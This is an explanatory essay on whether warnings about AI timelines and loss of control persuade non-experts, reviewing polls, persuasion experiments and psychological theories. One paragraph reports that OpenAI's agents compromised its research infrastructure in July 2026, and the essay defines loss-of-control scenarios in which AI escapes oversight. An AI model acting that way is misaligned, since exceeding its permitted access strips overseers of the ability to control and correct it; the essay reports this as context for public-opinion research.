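# Do warnings about AI timelines and loss of control persuade non-experts?

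## What the messages say and what it means to persuade

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from the companies that build it, from scientists, and from organisations that campaign on its risks. Two messages recur. The first is that very capable AI will arrive by some date, usually a near one. The second is that AI systems may come to act against human wishes, and that people may no longer be able to correct or stop them. Political scientists, pollsters and campaign groups have all tested how people outside the field respond to these messages. Their results sometimes appear to conflict, largely because they asked different people different questions.

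### Lab timelines

A lab timeline is a date or range that an AI developer, or a forecaster close to the field, gives for when AI will reach some high level of ability. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a prominent one on 6 September 2026, when its post *Research acceleration* (2026) reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". OpenAI already had what it called a research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Fortune (2026) described the automated researcher as a system that could also set its own research questions. An AI that does AI research can help build its successor, and OpenAI admitted in the same post that it does not yet know how to take that process all the way safely.

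A date like this is a company's target, though it sounds like a forecast, and OpenAI has changed what it expects to happen by then. In October 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's goal for March 2028 was a fully autonomous research system. In *Built for broad benefit*, published by June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. But for March 2028 they predicted only that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of its research alongside its own staff (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). Three months later OpenAI again gave March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher itself.

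In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away but could also be considerably further out. By powerful AI he means, among other things, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. A listener who remembers only "AI by 2028" has lost both the definition and the uncertainty, and anyone who tests timelines on the public has to decide how much of each to keep.

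### Loss of control

The best-known public warning about extinction from AI is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the San Francisco non-profit released on 30 May 2023. It calls for the world to treat this risk as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show how many experts already took it seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders had not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

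The sentence does not give a date or mechanism, or use the word "control". Loss of control is one route to extinction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts think such a scenario could end in human extinction, while others find it implausible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a lower threshold, requiring only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Someone could easily accept that a company might lose control of one model and still think talk of extinction absurd, so survey answers about either risk are a poor guide to opinion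 on the other. The broader term "existential risk" covers both extinction and the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity.

### Where concrete harms differ

Campaigners can instead talk about harms that people already see or can easily picture, such as fraud, job loss or injury to a child. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that what matters is whether people can see or picture the harm. They work for the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, and want to mobilise the public on AI risk. They write that nothing in anyone's life resembles a machine takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child, as in the August 2025 news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

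A harm can be easy to picture without being well documented. Scams and fraud that use AI are both easy to picture and well documented, although Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common they are. The evidence on job loss that they reviewed, which ran to December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment and some decline for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. A warning of mass unemployment by 2030 is therefore also a forecast, though of something easy to picture.

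People who warn about loss of control are beginning to have real incidents to cite. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. The incident falls well short of the scenario Bengio and colleagues describe, since the company could still shut its systems down, but it gives people a concrete example to picture.

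### The ladder of outcomes

In this literature, a message persuades people if it changes what they believe, worry about, support or do. Researchers measure these outcomes, which can be thought of as successive steps.

| Rung | What a change looks like | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The person has now heard the claim | How much have you heard about AI as a threat to humanity? |
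| Belief | The person thinks the claim more likely to be true | How probable is it that AI will cause human extinction? |
| Concern | The person worries more | How worried are you about losing control of AI? |
| Policy support | The person favours a law or programme | Should the government require safety tests? |
| Salience | The issue rises against other problems | What are the most important problems facing the country? |
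| Action | The person does something | Have you contacted a lawmaker about AI? |

The ladder image is a little misleading because people skip steps. For example, many will support a safety law for a technology they rarely think about.

In an invented example, a thousand adults watch a short video about a company that expects to automate AI research by 2028, and another thousand watch one about baking bread. Afterwards, 55% of the first group and 35% of the second think AI will do most scientific research within five years. In the first group 48% are worried about AI, compared with 47% in the second. In each group, 70% want mandatory safety tests and 2% name AI as the country's most important problem. The video raised belief by 20 points but had little or no effect on the other three measures, so a journalist could call it a success or a failure without misreporting a number. Support for testing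 was already 70% among people who had only watched the baking video, which left less room for any message to raise it.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) carries the abstract of an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults when AI might cause widespread job loss. Taken together, the messages raised concern about technological unemployment, but they did not change support for any of the proposed remedies, including a universal basic income and money for retraining.

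The widest gap in ordinary polling is between how many people say they are concerned about AI and how high they rank it among other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control. Yet when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a newsletter essay on American voters, describes the same pattern in the United States, where feeling towards AI is broadly negative but the issue has not reached the public's top 20. For anyone who wants legislation, this ranking may be the measure that matters most, since politicians can safely ignore a worry that voters rank low.

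### How researchers tell whether a message worked

To measure a message's effect, researchers need to know how people would have answered without it. They can't observe this directly for someone who has seen the message, so they use a control group that answers the same questions without seeing it. They assign participants to the groups at random. With enough people, the groups are then roughly alike in age, politics, prior worry about AI, and everything nobody thought to measure. Any difference between the groups' answers then comes from the message or from chance.

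Chance affects survey results more than readers tend to expect. Menon and Zhang divided 2,440 people between a control group and three groups that saw job losses forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060. If the groups were about equal, each had about 610 people. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of five percentage points between two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question, so finding "no effect" in such a study rules out a large effect but not a small one. It also matters which groups the researchers compare. Comparing everyone who saw a date with the control group tests whether a forecast of job loss worries people at all. Testing whether a nearer date worries them more requires comparing the dated groups with each other.

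In a before-and-after study, people answer the same questions before and after they receive a message, and there is no control group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used this design at a Harvard book talk on AI and extinction. The speaker was the second author, Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both questionnaires. Such a study is cheap and can reach audiences that no survey panel contains. But it can't separate the effect of the message from the effects of anything else that happened between the two questionnaires, or of having answered the same question an hour earlier.

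It is also exposed to demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researcher or speaker hopes to hear and shift their answers towards it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher risk, and that anonymous polling only partly relieves it. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because a person who reads an alarming article and is then asked about alarm can guess the purpose just as easily in an experiment.

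Some studies combine the two designs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions, read one of several packets of articles and then answered again, so the researchers could compare changes across packets. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks and was included to check that the method could detect changes in opinion. If that packet had changed nobody's answers, a null result for the milder packets would have meant very little.

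Warnings issued to the whole public have no control group. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement, and take this as a sign that such appeals do not mobilise people. This is suggestive, but we cannot know how many people would have searched without the statement.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is anyone without training in AI. Studies sample two different groups of non-experts. Some use a national sample, which is meant to represent a country's adults or voters, including the many who would never choose to read about AI. Others use educated, attentive people, such as lawmakers or those who go to public science lectures. This second group may influence governments more, but its members are not typical of the public, and lecture audiences are self-selected.

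Several surveys have used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's sentence, and agreement has varied widely. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Among the 89 people at the Harvard talk, 93% agreed before Soares began to speak. Only about 40% agreed in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, which suggests that education doesn't explain the audience's high agreement. AI advanced a great deal between the survey and the talk, but the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Of that audience, 47% said they had already heard a great deal about the arguments or knew them at expert level.

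The attendees' starting beliefs were also unusual. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although the Harvard version added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. If a talk raises such an audience's estimate, it has persuaded them in the sense used here, but it has also moved them further from the typical researcher's answer. Persuasion studies can't show whether the audience or the researchers are closer to the truth.

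### Three disputes

Menon and Zhang found that, in general, nearer dates produced no more concern about job loss than distant ones, though a good deal of campaigning depends on the common-sense idea that a danger two years off should frighten people more than one forty years off. The university's own publicity, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), instead describes workers as slightly more worried by a shorter timeline. The paper's abstract is the better guide, and the increase it reports came from pooling all three dates. The study concerns jobs, though, and leaves open how people react to a date for something stranger, like an automated AI researcher.

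People disagree more sharply about whether talk of extinction works worse than talk of concrete harms. Trippenbach and colleagues say it works worse. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Kestin and Soares can point out that, of the 15 attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk after an hour or so of discussion and none lowered it. These findings are compatible, because the first is about which short message might stir a broad public to act and the second is about what a few interested people believed after a long discussion. Much of the argument between the two camps comes from treating them as rival answers to one question.

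Finally, it is unclear whether people believe warnings that come from AI companies. A firm that calls its own product dangerous might seem unusually credible, because the admission appears to go against its interests, but it might equally seem to be boasting. Fortune (2026) called Amodei's January essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, because the remedies he proposed fitted Anthropic's existing brand so well. The magazine did not accuse him of insincerity. In September, when he called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei complained that speaking about these risks gets his company accused of hype and "doomerism". An experiment could test the effect of the source better than commentary can, by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning and attributing it to a chief executive for some and an independent scientist for others.

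## Psychological theories of why warnings work or fail

People who argue about how to warn the public about AI often appeal to psychology. Most of the theories they use come from health campaigns or laboratory studies of memory and judgement, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. Recent tests also support a few of these theories much less than their fame would suggest.

### Does a nearer danger feel more real?

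Construal level theory offers a reason for the common-sense idea that nearer dangers are more frightening. Its originators, the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, hold that people think about distant things abstractly and about near things in concrete detail. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, because it is unlikely, or because it happens to people unlike oneself. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest is working out what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

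On this account, someone who hears "2028" should picture particular consequences, such as losing their current job, while someone who hears "2060" should think vaguely about the future of humanity. The theory's core claim is only about how abstractly people think, and researchers treat any change in attitudes or behaviour as a later consequence. It is therefore a further assumption that the person who hears "2028" will also be more alarmed.

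The largest test of the core claim found very little effect. Calderon and colleagues coordinated 78 laboratories, which collected usable answers from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In the part on time, 2,941 people imagined doing everyday things either the next day or in the more distant future. For each of 19 actions, such as locking a door, they chose between a description of its purpose (securing the house) and one of its mechanics (putting a key in the lock). Those who imagined the distant future chose the more abstract description, the purpose, 9.41 times on average, compared with 9.09 times for those who imagined the next day. The difference divided by the typical spread of individual answers, a measure psychologists call d, was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the 1998 experiment that the laboratories were repeating.

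Distance in space and low likelihood had no detectable effect. Other participants rated the near date as feeling much closer than the far one (d = 0.98), so the problem was not that the two dates felt alike.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, objects that many participants in the test were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, and that some of the manipulations were weak or confusing. It also reports a new replication that did find an effect of time. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though, because the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues dropped the fifth of participants who had failed a comprehension check.

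Campaigners have little reason to assume that a near date for advanced AI will make the danger seem more concrete. This makes it less surprising that Menon and Zhang found that nearer forecasts of job loss raised no more concern than distant ones. A nearer date might still frighten people more for another reason, such as that they expect to be alive to see advanced AI.

### Fear and something to do about it

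Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) describes how people respond to frightening messages. They first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If they feel threatened, they then judge whether they can take the recommended action (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy). According to the summary in *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a paper on fear in speech and persuasion, people who feel threatened and able to act are more likely to protect themselves, while those who feel threatened but helpless may deny the message or avoid it.

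Extinction warnings seem to be at a disadvantage under this model. The Center for AI Safety's sentence gives the individual reader nothing to do. A campaigner can add a request, such as writing to a lawmaker. Most people can write a letter, but they may well doubt that it would restrain a company with billions of dollars at stake, so response efficacy is harder to establish. By contrast, a parent who hears that a chatbot could harm a child can take the phone away that evening. Under the model, warnings about concrete harms therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on how vivid they are. The model also implies that an extinction warning could work if it came with an action that people believed would be effective.

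*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of frightening messages on topics other than AI, covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a message designed to frighten them with people who saw a milder message or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.35. This means the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its position than about 61% of the comparison group. Effects varied widely between studies.

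The weak form of the model's prediction about efficacy is that fear works better when the message also says that the listener can act effectively. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for this, with an average effect of 0.43 for messages that included such a statement and 0.21 for those that didn't. The strong form is that fear without such a statement backfires. The evidence contradicted this, because even messages without the statement moved people in the intended direction on average. Small studies may help explain why the belief in backfiring persists. In one study that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, on bulimia, the message without an efficacy statement had an effect of −0.60 and the message with one had an effect of 1.40, but each figure came from only 22 people.

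Making a moderately frightening message more frightening seems to add little, but there is no good evidence for the common worry that it does damage. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference between moderate and high levels of fear in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison (d = −0.05), though the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24. They also found that messages worked better when they asked for a single act, such as getting a vaccination (d = 0.43), than for a repeated one, such as regular exercise (d = 0.21). This is mildly encouraging for campaigns that ask people to sign a petition.

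It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. Of the 248 samples, 202 involved health messages, and participants were on average 23 years old. About four in five studies measured the outcome on the same day as the message. Messages with and without efficacy statements mostly came from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Above all, health messages encourage people to protect themselves, whereas campaigns on AI risk usually ask them to support a law. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that frightening people about AI will generally backfire, but it can't reliably show how large the benefit would be.

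### Three proposed barriers

In their paper testing messages about jobs, children and extinction, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings have not mobilised the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They concede that they inferred this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their argument therefore depends on how strong that research is and how well it fits AI, and both vary across the three barriers.

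### Do people turn away from reminders of death?

The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They argued that knowing we will die causes anxiety, which people control by maintaining their self-esteem and their faith in their culture's values. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. The researchers then test whether the first group defends its culture more strongly, for example by preferring a patriotic essay to a critical one. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then provoke them to dismiss it.

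This explanation requires that a reminder bring death to mind and that people then respond defensively. There is good evidence for the first step. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran the writing exercise in 22 laboratories in 11 countries and analysed data from more than 3,400 people. Afterwards, some participants filled in the missing letters in fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words.

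Rife and colleagues found that the effect was strongest immediately, which doesn't fit terror management theory well. Terror management researchers often found defensive reactions only after a delay, and explained this by assuming that people push thoughts of death away at first and that the thoughts later return. The commentary *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* points out that Rife and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

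The defensive response itself has not replicated well. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) report that 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people in an attempt to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment. The original had found that Americans who reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The laboratories found little or no such effect, even when they followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers. Klein and colleagues do not conclude that the effect is unreal. The replications took place around the 2016 presidential election, a time when at least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failures in experiments with 101 Norwegians and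 784 Americans.

Reviews of the research on terror management theory disagree about how much of the evidence holds up. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They concluded that some real effects probably exist, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a Replication Index blog post, reanalysed the same data. After allowing for researchers' tendency to publish only successes, it could not rule out that every significant result was a false positive. On either view, this evidence is a weak foundation for a campaign's communications strategy.

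The fear-appeal studies offer more direct evidence, because 89 of them used the word "death" in the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from terror management theory about these messages, and none held up. One comparison gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues' view. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, against 0.34 for messages that didn't. The intervals around the two figures barely overlap, so the gap may be real, although the messages also covered different topics. Messages that mentioned death still persuaded people on average, and when researchers measured the outcome more than two weeks later, their effect was 0.35, close to the 0.46 for the others.

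Trippenbach and colleagues mention a case that fits badly with their claim about death. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion and policy. In a footnote they explain that nuclear destruction was not abstract in 1983, because millions of people remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This reasonably answers the objection that the danger was remote from people's lives, but it doesn't explain why viewers didn't turn away from a film about mass death.

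### Exponential growth and personal relevance

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. If a measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after a year. Someone who expects it to gain 3 every year will predict 16 after five years, but the true figure is 1,024. Laboratory work on the bias dates back at least to a 1975 study by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research from 2021 that found the bias in highly educated people, even those who knew about it. An audience of lawmakers or science enthusiasts would therefore not be immune.

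They argue that people who lack a feel for exponential growth will find it unrealistic that AI could speed up its own development. They think many readers dismissed *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, for this reason. That is plausible if AI progress does compound in this way. But the bias is an error people make when they extrapolate for themselves, and a listener who hears a lab's date, such as "March 2028", doesn't need to extrapolate. The bias might make that date sound implausibly early, but a listener who trusts the source could accept it anyway.

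In the classic experiments on the self-reference effect, people remembered an adjective better after judging whether it described them than after judging it in other ways. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding from memory to engagement, and argue that people pay little attention to dangers that have no counterpart in their own experience. Films such as *The Terminator* give people a picture of machines out of control, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these films make the subject seem like fantasy. Going from memory to engagement is a large step, though the fear-appeal studies give it some support. Messages that stressed only the listener's personal risk had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.23 for messages that stressed only the severity of the harm. However, few studies tested personal risk alone, and the uncertainty is too wide to be sure that the two effects differ.

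Newer experiments suggest that a message can make an issue personally relevant to people for whom it wasn't before. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a public misfortune. In one experiment, with 1,007 American participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to medical training grants. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. One control group read an expert's story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated.

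Writing the personalised story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with the same control group, policy support rose by 0.54 for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, the gain for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising, but they also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

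These results qualify the argument about personal relevance in two ways. First, a message can reduce remoteness: a satellite attack is also outside most people's experience, yet a few minutes of guided writing made it feel close. Second, making a danger feel close does not reliably change what people want governments to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues found larger effects among people who knew little about the issue beforehand, though not in every comparison. If the same holds for loss of control, a personal scenario should have the largest effect on people who have barely heard of the risk, few of whom attend evening lectures on AI.

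### Examples that come easily to mind

Trippenbach and colleagues base the positive side of their case on the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to the August 2025 coverage of suicides linked to chatbots, especially the death of a teenager, Adam Raine. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until then, and rose with the coverage. They think such stories lead people to believe that these deaths are more common than they may be, and recommend building campaigns on documented present-day harms. A campaigner who follows this advice has to decide how far to correct people's mistaken impression of how common the deaths are, because that impression makes the story effective.

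The search data are suggestive at best, as the paper acknowledges, because searches follow the news and may not lead to lasting engagement. The heuristic also doesn't give harms like these a permanent advantage. If people judge loss of control unlikely because they can't think of a case, real incidents, such as the one at OpenAI in July 2026, should gradually make the warning easier to believe.

### Rival explanations and predictions

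Low public interest in extinction from AI is compatible with all three barriers, so we can't tell from it which of them, if any, is at work. It is also compatible with the extended parallel process model, since people may see nothing useful to do. A simpler possible explanation is that people ignore the danger because they think it's improbable, which requires no special defence mechanism. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic outcomes from AI unlikely.

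Experiments could distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of a message at a time. For example, researchers could isolate the effect of mentioning death by comparing a warning that everyone will die with one that humanity will permanently lose power over its future. If people dismissed only the warning about death, that would support terror management theory. If both warnings failed until researchers added a credible action people could take, that would support Witte's model.

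| Theory | Message about AI | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Construal level theory | The same forecast, dated 2028 or 2060 | People think more concretely about the 2028 version and, if the theory extends to emotion, worry more |
| Extended parallel process model, strong form | A frightening warning with no effective action | People deny or avoid the message |
| Extended parallel process model, weak form | The same warning with and without an effective action | Both versions persuade, but the one with an action persuades more |
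| Terror management theory, as applied to AI | A warning that everyone will die | People dismiss it more than an equally severe warning that leaves out death |
| Exponential growth bias | A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development | People find the dates implausibly early |
| Self-reference effect | A threat to the listener's own job or child | People engage more than with a threat to humanity |
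| Availability heuristic | A warning tied to a well-known incident | People judge that kind of harm to be more likely |

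## Experiments that told people when advanced AI would arrive

If nearer dangers worry people more, then a forecast should worry them more when its date is sooner. Menon and Zhang tested this on 2,440 participants in March 2024, in the job-loss experiment they later published in *The Journal of Politics*. The control group saw no date. Everyone else read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text gave 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the date for this "transformative AI".

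Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They also reported how worried they were about losing work and how strongly they supported policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income.

### What the dates changed

The experts' forecasts had little effect on people's own beliefs about timing, which Menon and Zhang called "stubborn". According to UC Merced's press release, participants who read about the technology predicted automation somewhat sooner, but did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur. Even those who read that AI might replace nurses and programmers within about two years mostly kept the date they already had in mind.

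The results on worry are less clear. Menon and Zhang report an increase in concern in the abstract, which UC Merced also published, but they pooled the three dates to get that result. According to the release, only the 2060 date raised worry significantly when each date was considered separately. Probably all three dates raised worry a little, but only the 2060 group's increase was large enough to be statistically significant. If so, the release's claim that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious is roughly right if the comparison is with no date at all, but wrong if it is with more distant dates.

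These results also aren't good evidence that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2060 date raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 date by 0.09. With groups of this size, the first result would be statistically significant by the usual test and the second wouldn't, but chance could easily produce the 0.04 difference between them. Comparing three groups with a control group also gives a better than one in ten chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when none of the messages works, unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

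Zhang had found no effect on policy support before. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments in which she made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalisation. She did that work years before ChatGPT, so the result has held despite a large change in how familiar people are with AI.

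### What the experiment could have missed

With about 610 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups was √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations. A measured difference had to reach about 0.11 standard deviations (1.96 standard errors) to count as significant. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.16 standard deviations (2.8 standard errors), which is about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Pooling the three dated groups and comparing them with the control group gives the same 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13.

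Effects from other research on persuasion and psychological distance give a sense of what these numbers mean.

| True difference between two groups | Chance of detecting it with 610 people in each | An effect of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 29% | Distance in time on abstract thinking (Calderon and colleagues) |
| 0.16 | 80% | A personalised story, compared with an expert's, on support for science funding (Ashkinaze and colleagues) |
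| 0.29 | Over 99% | The average frightening message (Tannenbaum and colleagues) |

If telling people that advanced AI would arrive in 2026 rather than 2060 had increased worry as much as a typical fear appeal increases persuasion, Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected it. But they would have missed an effect of 0.08 standard deviations about seven times in ten. To detect an effect that small reliably, they would have needed roughly 2,450 people in each group, about as many as took part in the whole study. An effect of that size would shift responses to an evenly split question by about four percentage points, which would be useful to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

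A small average effect can also hide a large effect on the few people who believed the forecast. If a fifth of the 2026 group accepted the date and their worry rose by 0.4, while everyone else's stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.08. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Since the dates barely shifted people's own expectations, the experiment was a reasonable test of whether announcing a near date raises worry, but a poor test of whether believing one does. The effect of the announcement is the more practical question for campaigners, because the announcement is all they can control.

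The experiment was about jobs, so its results may not carry over to dates for loss of control. Public opinion has also changed since early 2024. In a Pew Research Center report, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was rising among young adults, who worry that it will take jobs. In a survey in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. If the experiment were repeated today, the control group would be more worried, leaving less room for a message to increase worry. But people might now find a date two years away much easier to believe.

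### Were the near dates too hard to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. It was closer to what most AI researchers had been predicting. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, the year in Menon and Zhang's most distant forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), published two months before the experiment, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. They put the chance that machines could fully automate all human occupations at 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

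Probably few participants had read these surveys, but they could still doubt that machines would be ready to replace teachers and nurses in two years. Their own forecasts changed only a little, which is what we'd expect if most of them dismissed the date. Who gives the date may also matter. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

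*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A polling firm questioned them between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before answering questions about "superhuman AI", they read that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, and they expected superhuman AI to take much longer to arrive. Without a control group, the survey can't rule out that the description persuaded some people, but it plainly didn't persuade most of them.

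Most of these respondents thought companies would develop expert-level AI (75%) and superhuman AI (67%). Those who knew most about what current systems can do were the most likely to expect expert-level AI (86%, compared with 59% of those who knew least). People seem readier to accept that something will happen than that it will happen at a particular speed, which is a problem for a campaign built around a date.

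### Or did people already expect AI soon?

A rival explanation is that participants in Menon and Zhang's experiment already expected advanced AI to arrive soon. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports results from AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), the Sentience Institute's nationally representative American survey. In 2023, the survey's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was only two years. The typical respondent therefore expected AGI by about 2025, and expected timelines were getting shorter. If participants in the experiment thought the same way, a forecast of 2026 would have seemed slightly late.

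Respondents probably did not mean these forecasts literally. In Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median forecast was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, so respondents expected machines to match people and far surpass them at the same time. They also put "AGI" and "human-level AI" three years apart, though specialists use the terms for much the same thing. The survey did not define the terms, and some respondents may have taken AGI to mean something like the chatbots they had already used.

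Americans were already giving short forecasts years before ChatGPT appeared. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an early pilot survey in which they gave a median probability of 44% that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2027, and 62% by 2037. They expected it sooner than AI experts did. These answers may reflect real beliefs, or they may be how people respond when asked to put a number on something they have rarely thought about.

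Questions that spell out what the machines would do get much more cautious answers. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Fors Connolly and colleagues describe the expected date as more than 20 years away, compared with six to ten years for major medical breakthroughs, which 82.6% expected. Swedes and Americans may differ, but I think the wording matters more than nationality.

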